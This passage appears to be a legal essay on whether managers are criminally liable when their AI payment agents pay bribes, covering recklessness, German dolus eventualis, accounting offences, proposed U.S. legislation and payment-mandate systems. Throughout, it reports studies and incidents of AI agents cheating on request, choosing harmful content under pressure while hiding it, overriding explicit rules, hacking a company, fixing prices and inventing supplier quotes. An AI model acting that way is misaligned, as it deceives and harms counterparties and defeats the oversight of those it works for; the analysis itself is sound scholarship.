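Disregarding internal advice makes the deviation look worse. NPR reports that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. An importer that had refused its compliance officer's request for a payee check would have the same kind of problem. Gervais and Nay say that continued deployment without meaningful safeguards may "at some point" become a gross deviation, but they do not say when. That point probably depends on facts like these.

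### The Law Commission's misled investors

Recklessness can be hard to prove even when it is enough for the offence. The Law Commission's discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, gives the example of section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which covers people who knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, if they intend it to induce someone to enter into certain financial agreements or are reckless about whether it will.

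In the example, a company uses an AI system for all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false statements about the company's products, and begins to make them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. The Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements and considers whether the company was reckless about their truth. To be reckless, the company would have to be aware of a risk that the system would send false statements, and take that risk unreasonably.

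The Commission has two doubts about this. The company knew that the system was making statements, but did not know of any particular one. Also, because the system was autonomous and adaptive, people at the company may not have foreseen the risk, or may have thought it so unlikely that taking it was reasonable, given how the system had been developed, trained and deployed.

The first doubt seems to apply more to knowledge than to recklessness. An editor who prints whatever a notorious liar sends him, without reading it, does not know which sentences are false, but he is certainly reckless about them. The second doubt is much more serious, because section 89 does not help a prosecutor if the people in charge honestly and reasonably thought that the system would tell the truth.

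The example also shows why the decision to launch may be the wrong one to examine. The system became dishonest by learning what worked, so a test before launch might have found nothing. Fault is more likely to lie in a later decision, such as letting the system keep running without reading its output after sales rose sharply or investors began to complain. The same is true of an importer's agent that makes a practice of paying officers' relatives only after a first payment has succeeded.

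### Why proven recklessness does not prove bribery

Suppose the prosecutor proves every element of recklessness against the importer's manager. The manager had seen the agent offer money to an official, and he had no reason to leave out the payee check, which any decent manager would have included. He would still be acquitted under the main American and British bribery offences, because he did not act "corruptly" or with the intention they require. Gervais and Nay are right that awareness of a substantial risk can satisfy the mental element of a crime, but only if the legislature has made recklessness sufficient for that crime.

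The Model Penal Code's bribery offence might seem to be an exception. It names no mental state and covers anyone who confers a benefit "as consideration for" an official's decision. Under the Code's general rule, an offence that names no mental state requires at least recklessness. A prosecutor in a state that copied both provisions could argue that the manager recklessly conferred a benefit as consideration for a tariff ruling.

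A court would probably reject this. A benefit is consideration for a decision because somebody offers it in exchange for that decision, so the phrase describes the payer's aim. A person can recklessly let money reach an official, but it is hard to see how anyone could recklessly propose a bargain. Although the agent did propose a bargain, the manager's recklessness about that does not make the proposal his.

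### Dolus eventualis in German law

German bribery law comes closer to covering the reckless deployer. Section 334 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who offers, promises or grants an official a benefit in return for an official act that breaches the official's duties. The benefit can go to a third party, so the brother's consultancy could be the recipient. The offence requires intent but not purpose or certain knowledge, so German courts accept dolus eventualis.

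A person has this form of intent if he recognises that a result is possible and accepts it, or at least resigns himself to it, for the sake of something he wants. If he seriously trusts that the result will not happen, he is only consciously negligent, and German law has no offence of negligent bribery.

The standard illustration is a 1955 Federal Court of Justice case. Two men who wanted to rob an acquaintance considered throttling him with a leather strap, but were afraid of killing him and chose a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap, and he died. The court held that they had intended his death in the legal sense, although they would have preferred to avoid it, because they had accepted it to get what they wanted.

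On this reasoning, a manager who expects some bribes and launches the agent for its savings cannot defend himself by saying that he would be glad if no bribes were paid. In an American court, the same statement could be his best evidence that he had no corrupt purpose. He would have a better defence in Germany if he had installed a payee check and believed that it worked, because he could then say that he had seriously trusted, rather than vaguely hoped, that no bribes would be paid.

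Dolus eventualis and recklessness can therefore give different results for the same careless manager. An American jury applying the Code can find a manager who was aware of a substantial risk reckless even if he felt sure that things would turn out well. A German court would have to consider whether his confidence was genuine. But dolus eventualis does not require a gross deviation from ordinary standards, so a manager who accepts a fairly small risk of bribery might be guilty of an intentional crime.

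The acceptance must also come while the defendant can still prevent the harm. In 2016 two men raced through red lights in central Berlin, and one of them killed another driver at a junction. The trial court convicted both of murder and found that they had accepted the possibility of a death no later than when they entered the junction. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice quashed the convictions, because by then the drivers could no longer have prevented the crash. After a new trial it upheld the murder conviction of the driver who had hit the victim's car. A prosecutor would likewise have to show that the manager accepted the possibility of bribes when he launched the agent, or while he could still have stopped it.

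Germany also fines business owners who intentionally or negligently fail to supervise their businesses, if proper supervision would have prevented an offence or made it much harder to commit. Careless deployment could easily meet that standard of fault. But the fine requires an underlying offence, and a bribe that no human intended may not qualify, for much the same reason it may not under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act.

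### Australia's abandoned offence

Australia came close to making reckless foreign bribery a crime. Its existing offence required intent to influence a foreign official. In April 2017 the government published draft amendments that would have added a second offence, for people who were reckless about whether their conduct would improperly influence an official.

That offence would have suited the importer's case well. The Australian law covers a person who provides a benefit to someone else or causes one to be provided, and the recipient need not be the official. A prosecutor could have argued that the manager caused the $900 payment by launching the agent and was reckless about its effect on the customs officer. The prosecutor would not have had to prove a corrupt purpose or rely on a theory about the legal status of software.

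The government left the offence out of the bill it introduced in December 2017. Business and legal groups had objected during the consultation that companies trading in countries with a lot of corruption are nearly always aware of some risk, and might become criminals by misjudging it. The bill kept another proposal, a corporate offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which the government appears to have regarded as the better way to deal with companies that ignore what is done for them abroad. Parliament passed a version of it in 2024.

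This exchange made sense when companies paid bribes through people. A local sales agent who bribes an official has the necessary intention himself, so the company can be liable for failing to prevent his crime without proof that a manager was reckless. With an AI agent, there may be no such crime to prevent. The abandoned offence would have applied to the manager directly, but its replacement depends on an associate committing bribery. Australia may therefore have dropped the more useful offence for cases involving AI agents, though nobody had reason to think so in 2017.

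### Accounting offences

Prosecutors could also charge the manager over the company's books and financial controls, which he does know about. Besides banning bribery, the FCPA requires public companies to keep records that fairly reflect their transactions and to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's "general or specific authorization". The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a civil case against a company that fails to meet these requirements without proving that the failure was intentional.

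Criminal liability under the Act is narrower. Since 1988 it has applied only to a person who knowingly falsifies a record, or knowingly circumvents or fails to implement a system of internal accounting controls. The violation must also be wilful. The maximum sentence for an individual is 20 years, compared with five for the Act's bribery offences.

The rule on records is of little use against the importer's manager. If the agent entered the $900 as a fee for tariff advice, the entry is false, but the manager did not know that. In the Scoular case, by contrast, employees directed the payments that brokers then billed as reinspection fees.

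The rule on controls is much more promising because it changes what the manager has to know. When he launches the agent, he cannot be sure that it will pay a bribe, but if he configured it or approved its design, he may be certain that it lacks a payee check. The prosecutor would not need to estimate the chance of a bribe, or even prove that the agent paid one.

The defence could reply that every payment followed management's wishes because the manager gave the agent a general authorization to pay suppliers. That argument is weak if company policy forbids payments to officials' relatives and the agent can make them anyway, because controls are meant to prevent such payments. A better defence is that the Act refers to failing to implement a *system*. A company with spending limits, monthly audits and one missing check probably has a system, though a flawed one. The Act also requires only the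 degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The offence therefore best fits a manager who knowingly gave an agent access to the company's money with almost no controls. These provisions do not normally apply if the importer is privately owned.

Australia has gone further with false accounting than it did with bribery. Since 2016 it has had two offences of false dealing with accounting documents, one of which requires only recklessness. That offence covers a person who makes or alters such a document, or fails to make one that the law requires, and is reckless about whether this will facilitate, conceal or disguise a benefit that is not legitimately due. The maximum prison sentence is five years, compared with ten for the intentional offence. A manager who let an agent describe its own payments in the ledger, knowing that it had mislabelled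 some before, might be guilty of the recklessness offence. The prosecutor would still have to show that the agent's entries counted as the manager's.

### Endangerment

Some crimes consist of creating a danger, whether or not anyone comes to harm. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly place another person in danger of death or serious injury. Bribing a customs officer does not normally create that kind of danger, so this offence would not normally cover it. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could write new offences for people who create unjustifiable risks by deploying inadequately controlled AI systems.

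For payment agents, an offence of this kind would be complete at launch. The guilty mind and the guilty act would occur at the same time, and there would be no need to treat the agent's payment as the manager's. The law would also treat two equally careless managers alike, even if only one of their agents happened to meet a corrupt officer. Gervais and Nay cite attempt as one precedent for punishing people when no harm has occurred, but it fits this offence poorly because attempt generally requires purpose under the Code. Reckless endangerment and dangerous driving are closer precedents.

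Defining the danger is difficult because almost any agent that can pay suppliers could also pay a bribe. Gervais and Nay accept that broad endangerment laws might discourage innovation and propose confining them to high-risk settings. A legislature could list specific acts, such as giving an agent unsupervised payment authority in dealings with customs or public procurement after an evaluation has shown it offering bribes. Companies could obey such a list more easily than a general ban on risky deployment, but tying liability to evaluation results would give them a reason to avoid evaluations, unless the law required them.

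Gervais and Nay want criminal law to be a backstop to civil liability and regulation. They worry that stretching the mental element too far would damage the credibility of criminal law. A separate endangerment offence avoids some of that stretching, because a careless manager can be convicted of it without being labelled a briber.

### What American officials have said about reckless testing

No American prosecutor has yet had to make these choices in a bribery case, but the hacking incidents have produced a public argument about reckless companies. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a clause covering a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional.

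That clause helps explain why three former prosecutors disagreed in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times. Michael Zweiback thinks prosecutors have statutes they can use, and added that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to make an example of a reckless company. Kiran Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were intentionally trying to hack anyone. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, said the case law could go "a bunch of different ways".

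Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it exists today. The department's policy supports him, since it tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the reports on the hacks would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it also adds a human with a guilty mind, which the real cases lack.

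Raj and Bailey seem to have the stronger argument about current law. Recklessness in testing is a serious fault, but the statute still requires an intentional break-in. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports that participants in an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus similarly warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent did something unlawful.

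Remarks by current federal law enforcement officials suggest that a bribery case built only on recklessness would not be a priority, although the remarks are about hacking and do not bind prosecutors. FBI Director Kash Patel spoke of pursuing people who create models to commit crimes, but he also told Senator Josh Hawley that the bureau could not punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered. Neither remark covers a company whose lawful agent misbehaves on its own. Attorney General Todd Blanche left more room for such a case, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

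### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

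The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported the same day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that it had been introduced. It was not law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was still advising businesses on what would happen if it passed.

Summaries of the proposal differ on what makes the operator at fault. In the version above, the operator knowingly runs the agent and the agent is reckless. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley wrote that his legislation would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which means the human decision is reckless. The same article describes users who knowingly deploy an agent and "allow" it to commit crimes, which might require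 them to know about the crimes.

The difference matters because almost everyone who uses an AI agent knows they are running one. If that is all the operator must know, a careful company and a careless one are equally exposed, and the offence comes close to liability without fault. It is also unclear how a court would decide that software had been reckless, since recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk. Judges could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been reckless, but that would not establish anything about the operator.

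A direct copy for bribery would punish an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly pays a bribe. The wording fits badly. Damage to a computer can be a side effect of something else, but the agent paid the consultancy in order to get a lower duty. Following Hawley's op-ed instead, a legislature could make it an offence if:

1. a person gives an AI agent payment authority, or leaves it in place;
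2. he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agent will offer or give something of value to influence an official; and
3. the agent does so.

The third condition would need a definition, because the law does not recognise intentions in software. The statute could treat the payment as if a human had made it for the reasons in the agent's logs, as a court might under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act. The logs would then establish what kind of payment it was, and the manager's guilt would depend on his own awareness under the second condition.

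The importer's manager would be guilty of this offence if he had seen the agent offer money to an official and still launched it without a check on payees, but not if he had never thought of bribery. A company that had tested the agent thoroughly, found no sign of bribery and restricted whom it could pay would have a strong defence even if the agent then paid a bribe.

The bill's rule for developers would be more controversial if Congress extended it to bribery. A developer would then be criminally liable if it had "reason to know" that its model could pay bribes and did not build reasonable safeguards. Congress deleted the words "reason to know" from the FCPA's clause on intermediaries in 1988. Restoring them for AI developers would hold a company that built a general-purpose model to a stricter standard than a company that hires a human broker to deal with customs.

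## Spending powers and objectives as evidence of intent

Almost every deployment leaves a record of the agent's payment settings, which are evidence of what the manager made possible, and of its instructions, which are evidence of what he wanted. Generous spending limits prove little about his intent on their own. An objective can prove more, especially if the manager believed that the agent had no lawful way to meet it.

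### What payment controls reveal

Many payment controls, such as a cap on the size of each payment, exist to protect the company's money, and a manager can relax them without thinking of bribery. The importer's agent paid the consultancy $900, and the brokers in the Scoular case paid officials about $2,000 per train, so a cap low enough to stop such bribes would also stop most freight bills. A manager who sets the cap at $50,000 instead of $5,000 accepts a bigger loss if the agent makes a mistake, but either cap would allow the $900 payment.

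Approval thresholds can be evidence of intent in a similar way. Suppose a person must approve any payment above $1,000. A $900 bribe then goes out without review, as do thousands of honest payments. If the importer has for years let its clerks spend up to $1,000 without approval, the manager has only continued an old practice. The threshold would be much stronger evidence of corrupt intent if he had raised it from $500 to $1,000 one week after a broker told him that officers at the port expected $900.

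An approved-payee list is more relevant to bribery, because a bribe needs a recipient. If the agent can pay only listed firms, somebody has to add the brother's consultancy before the agent can pay it, and investigators can ask that person why. But a manager may leave out the list simply to save work, so its absence is better evidence of recklessness than of intent to bribe.

The power to buy gift cards, prepaid cards or cryptocurrency is harder to explain. Freight companies send invoices and accept bank transfers, while an officer taking a bribe may prefer something he can spend without a bank record. Even so, an unusual power can have an innocent explanation. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 managers, ten want their agents to pay bribes. Five of those ten let their agents buy gift cards, and so do 200 of the honest managers, perhaps as rewards for staff. Only 5 of the 205 managers who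 granted this power, or about 2%, are corrupt, so a prosecutor would need other evidence as well.

Using the agent at a port where officers often ask for bribes is also only limited evidence of intent. Honest importers use the same port, so the location does not show that the manager wanted to bribe anyone. But if he knew the port's reputation, it is harder for him to deny having thought about bribery.

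### Commissions and budgets

Prosecutors have long treated unexplained payments to human sales agents as a sign of bribery. The warning signs in the Justice Department's FCPA guide include excessive commissions and consulting agreements that describe the services only vaguely. If a company normally pays a 3% commission but pays 15% to one agent in one country, its managers should be able to explain what the extra 12% bought.

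An AI agent's budget only limits what the agent can spend. A manager who sets it at $500,000 when $300,000 would be enough has not paid anyone the extra $200,000, and may only have wanted to avoid interruptions.

The comparison with commissions works better when the manager sets aside money for a vague purpose. Suppose the agent already has budgets for duty, freight, storage and brokers' fees, and the manager adds $40,000 for "customs relations". If he can't name a lawful service the agent might buy with it, he is in much the same position as the company that paid 15%.

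### Signed mandates

Payment companies are building systems that would give investigators a better record of what a user allowed. One detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

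1. The agent drafts an "open mandate", a set of limits within which it may buy without asking again.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows the limits to the user. If the user approves them, the software signs the mandate cryptographically.
3. The agent finds a purchase and signs a "closed mandate" with the exact payee and amount.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the open one, and refuse the purchase if it breaks a limit.

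According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user can limit the payees, the size of each payment, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may pay. Mastercard introduced a similar product for businesses, Agent Pay for Machines, in June 2026. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, it lets a business define what its agents may buy, enforces spending limits at the point of payment and keeps an auditable record of each transaction.

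Such a record could help either side. If the importer's manager had signed a mandate for 40 named payees that did not include the consultancy, the system would have refused the $900 payment. If the agent had then paid another way, such as with a company card, the signed list would be good evidence that the manager had not wanted it to pay the consultancy. If he had instead signed a mandate that let the agent pay anyone up to $1,000 for a year, the prosecutor could prove that he had approved those terms and when. He could not easily blame a default setting he had never seen. He might also have to explain why the mandate lasted a year, because AP2 recommends that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

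In AP2's documentation, "verifiable intent" means the user's instructions for a purchase, not the purpose that bribery law requires. The payment mandate has fields for the payee, the amount and the payment method, but none for the reason. A linked record lists what the agent bought, but the seller writes and signs that description, and the brother's consultancy would presumably have written "tariff advice". A manager who wants bribes paid could therefore sign the same mandate as one who wants cheaper freight. The agent also drafts the limits, so the signature doesn't show that the manager thought of them.

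These records are least useful for open-ended tasks, which leave the most room for a bribe. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes a framework that American Express published in October for recording instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget. The company plans to protect customers from their agents' errors, but it warns that claims may fail if the customer's intent was subjective, as in a request for the "best" product. An instruction to "cut import costs" is similarly unclear, because nobody can tell from it whether a $900 consultancy fee was allowed.

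The technology consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority*, recommends that companies link each agent's authority to a business purpose, a responsible owner and a defined class of payees. The owner's name would help a prosecutor in a large company where several people set up the agent. The recorded purpose could also clear an honest manager. Thoughtworks also warns that a model's explanation of its decision is not a faithful record of what caused it, so lawyers on both sides should be careful with the reasons in an agent's logs.

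### Ambitious and impossible targets

Suppose the importer spends $2 million a year on import costs, of which $1.2 million is duty and $800,000 is freight, storage and fees. If the manager tells the agent to cut the total by 10%, the agent has to save $200,000, a quarter of the non-duty costs. That is ambitious, but an agent that bargains hard might manage it, so the target is evidence only that the manager wanted to save money.

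If the manager tells the agent to cut the total by half, it has to save $1 million. Even free freight and storage would save only $800,000, so the duty would have to fall by at least $200,000. Suppose also that the importer must keep buying the same goods from the same country, and that its customs lawyer has told the manager that the current tariff heading is correct. The manager then knows of no lawful way to meet the target, and a jury could reasonably ask how he expected the agent to do it.

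He might have an innocent explanation. Managers often set targets that they don't expect anyone to reach, and he may never have checked whether this one was achievable. Intent depends on what he believed, so a target that was in fact impossible proves little if he thought the agent could meet it. An impossible target also doesn't point specifically to bribery, because the agent could instead cut the duty fraudulently by understating the value of the goods.

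The instruction "do whatever it takes" is more ambiguous than it sounds. People say it to encourage hard work, and a manager may put it in a prompt because he has heard that emphatic wording improves results. It mentions neither payments nor officials, unlike the instruction to pay "whoever you need to" in the Justice Department's hypothetical, and could as easily mean negotiating at length with freight companies.

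An instruction that leaves the means to the agent is more serious when it comes with an extreme target and a threat. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents run coffee businesses, includes such a prompt, written to put agents under pressure. It sets a revenue target of $20,000, more than any model had reached without a target. The agent will lose its role if it falls short, profits and costs do not count, and "How you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision." A manager who gave these instructions to a real agent would have told it that only the revenue target mattered. That would be good evidence of indifference to the means, which supports a finding of recklessness more readily than one of corrupt purpose.

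### People who delegate by setting a goal

Experiments on human volunteers suggest that never having asked for a bribe is weaker evidence of a manager's innocence than a defence lawyer may claim. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could earn more by having a machine cheat for them.

The first study had 597 participants. Each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so a participant could earn more by reporting higher numbers than the die had shown. The true total was 35 and the maximum was 60, which means that nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways, and the share who chose honest reporting varied greatly:

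| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to do this, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not.

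The die-task experiment helps a prosecutor answer the claim that a manager who wanted bribes would have asked for them. Many people who want a dishonest result evidently prefer an instruction that doesn't mention it. But giving such an instruction doesn't show that a manager wanted bribes. Only false reports could raise the profit in the die task, so anyone who turned the dial towards profit was choosing cheating, whereas the importer's agent had many honest ways to cut costs. The experiment is therefore closest to the case of a manager who knows that no lawful method will meet his target.

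Two other results favour the defence. In the second study, about half the participants delegated, whichever method they had, so the dial did not lead more people to delegate than the explicit rules did. This gives little support to the idea that people hand tasks to machines in order to cheat. In a later study, 390 participants wrote instructions in plain English, as a manager would for an AI agent. Only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and participants asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from machines.

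Across the die task and a second task about declaring taxable income, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than those available in late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold. A manager who gives a purchasing clerk a corrupt instruction runs a real risk of refusal. If the importer's clerk had refused to "sort things out" with customs, and the manager had then given the same job to an AI agent, the switch would be strong evidence of what he wanted.

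### Agents under pressure

Experiments on AI agents measure how often the software engages in misconduct when nobody asks for it. The results can show that an objective was dangerous, but they are evidence against the manager only if he knew about the danger.

An ordinary profit motive does not always lead to misconduct. *CoffeeBench* found no misconduct when agents simply had to maximise net income, and none of the evaluated agents messaged its direct rival. A manager who had seen results like these could honestly think it safe to tell an agent to save money.

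Pressure can change this. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models acted as investors in internet memes. For each of 98 news events, an agent read about the event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. It earned points based on the post's likely popularity. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a public figure. In one version of the simulation the agent was under little pressure, and in the other it had to hit a financial target to stay in the market.

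All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%. Both versions of the prompt warned that unethical memes might result in removal. The rule that eliminated unsuccessful agents had more effect than threatening language, which suggests that a manager's angry tone matters less than the consequences he attaches to the target. Even without pressure, the models chose harmful memes between 26% and 79% of the time, so the pressure strengthened an existing tendency.

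Bribing an official is far more serious than posting an offensive meme, and a model might treat it that way, but two of the findings still matter for a bribery investigation. The agents chose harmful memes more often from the first round rather than gradually, so a short trial with the real objective might reveal a similar problem before launch. The agents also became less open about the harm. Without pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43% of the time. Investigators who search an agent's logs for signs that it recognised a bribe may therefore find the fewest where the manager put it under the most pressure.

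Pressure on the agent can also come from the other party. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) reports that, in a simulated financial market, the way the other party presented gains and losses made an agent more likely to collude. The effect came mainly from the accumulated conversation. A customs officer might influence an importer's agent similarly by repeatedly reminding it how much a delay will cost. If the logs contain weeks of such messages before the $900 payment, the manager's objective may have done little to cause it.

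The objective may also come from training instead of the prompt. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five AI models bargained over groceries. When only one side knew the other's price limit, the informed agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Training agents to make more money made them better at bargaining and less honest. If the importer had trained its agent further on cost savings alone, an investigator who read only the prompt would miss the agent's main objective.

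*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) suggests a way to separate the manager's contribution from the agent's. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to deliver an outcome and another that only ties its performance score to that outcome. Investigators could similarly run the importer's agent many times with the manager's exact wording and many times with a milder version. If the agent paid officials' relatives only under the manager's wording, that would be good evidence that the wording caused the payment, but investigators would still have to prove that the manager expected it to.

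### Instructions that forbid bribery

The manager may respond that the prompt told the agent never to pay a bribe. If he meant that instruction and thought it would work, he had no corrupt purpose, even if he was naive. The hospital and the trading firm in Peterson and Nolette's hypotheticals could make the same defence. The defence is weaker if recklessness is enough for the offence, because the manager may have known that agents do not always follow such instructions.

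Köbis and colleagues tried to stop AI models from cheating with three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder about the die task and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which sets an agent's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. In the die task, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the request. But these users had asked the models to cheat, so the ban contradicted their request. An agent whose manager has asked only for savings has less reason to ignore a ban.

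Agents also break rules without being asked to. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, gave three models customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, with written policies to follow. Between 27% and 78% of the tasks that the benchmark counted as successes involved some violation, such as misstating a policy to the customer. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a score for agents that override an explicit constraint by arguing that the goal is important enough to justify it. If the importer's agent had recorded such an argument before paying the consultancy, the log would help the manager by showing that the agent had taken his ban into account and gone against it.

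Companies have tried a similar defence for the acts of human employees. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), an antitrust case, the purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to an association promoting the city to convention organisers. His superiors had told him not to take part in such a boycott. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction and added that a company cannot clear itself with general instructions unless it enforces them in proportion to the obvious risks.

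In *Hilton* a human employee had made the threat, and the court attributed his crime to his employer despite the ban. When an AI agent pays the bribe, there may be no guilty employee, and the ban matters as evidence of the manager's own purpose, so it should count for more than it did in *Hilton*. But enforcement, which concerned the court, is still a good guide to whether the manager meant what he wrote. A ban on payments to officials and their relatives is convincing if he also had staff check new payees. A single sentence about obeying the law, copied from a template, looks like a formality if he also set a target that he thought no lawful method could meet and never looked at a payment.

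A specific ban can also count against the manager. If he wrote "never pay relatives of customs officers", he can hardly claim that he never considered the possibility, and awareness of the risk is part of recklessness. Courts should be careful with this argument, because it could encourage managers to leave such bans out. The ban is also a precaution, and if he reasonably expected it to work, it would help to show that he had not disregarded the risk.

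### Three versions of the importer's case

In each version below, the agent pays $900 to the consultancy in September and nobody at the importer notices.

| | Weak case | Middling case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending powers | The agent can pay up to $1,000 without approval, as clerks always could, and staff check who owns each new payee | The agent can pay anyone, with no checks, at a port where the manager knows that officers ask for money | The same, plus prepaid cards and $40,000 for "customs relations" |
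| Objective | Cut import costs by 10% | Cut import costs by half, or the importer will replace the agent | Get the lower tariff heading by October, after customs has refused it twice |
| Ban on bribery | A specific ban on paying officials or their relatives | One general sentence from a template | The manager deletes the ban after the second refusal |

In the weak case, suppose the staff check failed because the brother had registered the consultancy in a friend's name. The manager wanted modest savings and took a precaution that would normally have worked. His ban shows that he had thought about bribery, but nothing suggests that he wanted or expected it. He is not guilty of any of the main bribery offences, and was probably not even negligent.

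The middle case is good evidence of recklessness. The manager knew that officers at the port asked for money, and he left out the check that might have stopped the agent from paying them. A German court might go further and find that he had accepted the possibility of bribes for the sake of the savings. An American prosecutor would still need to prove a corrupt purpose, and the target of halving costs is only part of that proof. Emails could supply the rest. If the customs lawyer had written that the duty could not lawfully be reduced, and the manager had replied, "The agent will find a way", a jury could infer that he was counting on unlawful means. It would still have to decide whether he had in mind bribery or some other way of cheating customs. If he had avoided asking the lawyer because he feared the answer, the prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, but that would help prove knowledge,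 not purpose.

In the strong case, none of the manager's instructions mentions a bribe, and he could give a separate explanation for each choice: the prepaid cards were for drivers' fuel, the $40,000 was for trade association events, and he deleted the ban to shorten the prompt. These explanations become much less believable if he made all three changes in the week after customs refused the lower heading for the second time. A jury could reasonably conclude that he wanted the agent to buy the decision. Under the FCPA, his instructions could then amount to authorising payments to officials, because he had set money aside for dealings with customs and had a particular ruling in mind.

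Even then, the prosecutor should establish which budget the $900 came from. If it came from the money for customs relations, the payment is what the manager seems to have had in mind. If the agent took it from the ordinary budget for advice, the defence could argue that this payment had nothing to do with his plan. The manager's best answer would be a message from the same week asking the customs lawyer what a formal appeal would cost, because it would give the $40,000 a lawful purpose.

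## Test results that showed bribery, and who knew of them

A manager who has seen his agent offer money to an official in a test cannot later say that bribery never occurred to him. Prosecutors would value such a test result highly, but few managers will have seen one. More will have read about published evaluations in which AI agents ran simulated shops or governments. Those agents often lied and fixed prices, but they did very little that a bribery statute would cover.

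### The vending machine tests

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business and scores it on its bank balance after a year. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. In the summer of 2026, the company set Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against one another and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

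Opus 5 behaved worst. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers, proposed or joined price-fixing schemes, and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. The models could write to management, but every message got the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

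None of this is bribery. Inventing quotes is deceit, and agreeing on a minimum price may well create an illegal cartel, but a rival who joins the agreement betrays nobody, because he is free to set his own prices.

An agent's behaviour in a test resembles bribery only if it offers money or favours to get another party to act against a duty or interest that party should serve. Paying a rival company's sales manager to keep his employer's prices high would qualify, and section 1 of the UK Bribery Act covers business functions as well as public ones. But a model in Vending-Bench has no money separate from its business, so a favour to a rival model benefits the rival's business. The other parties in these accounts are suppliers and customers, not officials.

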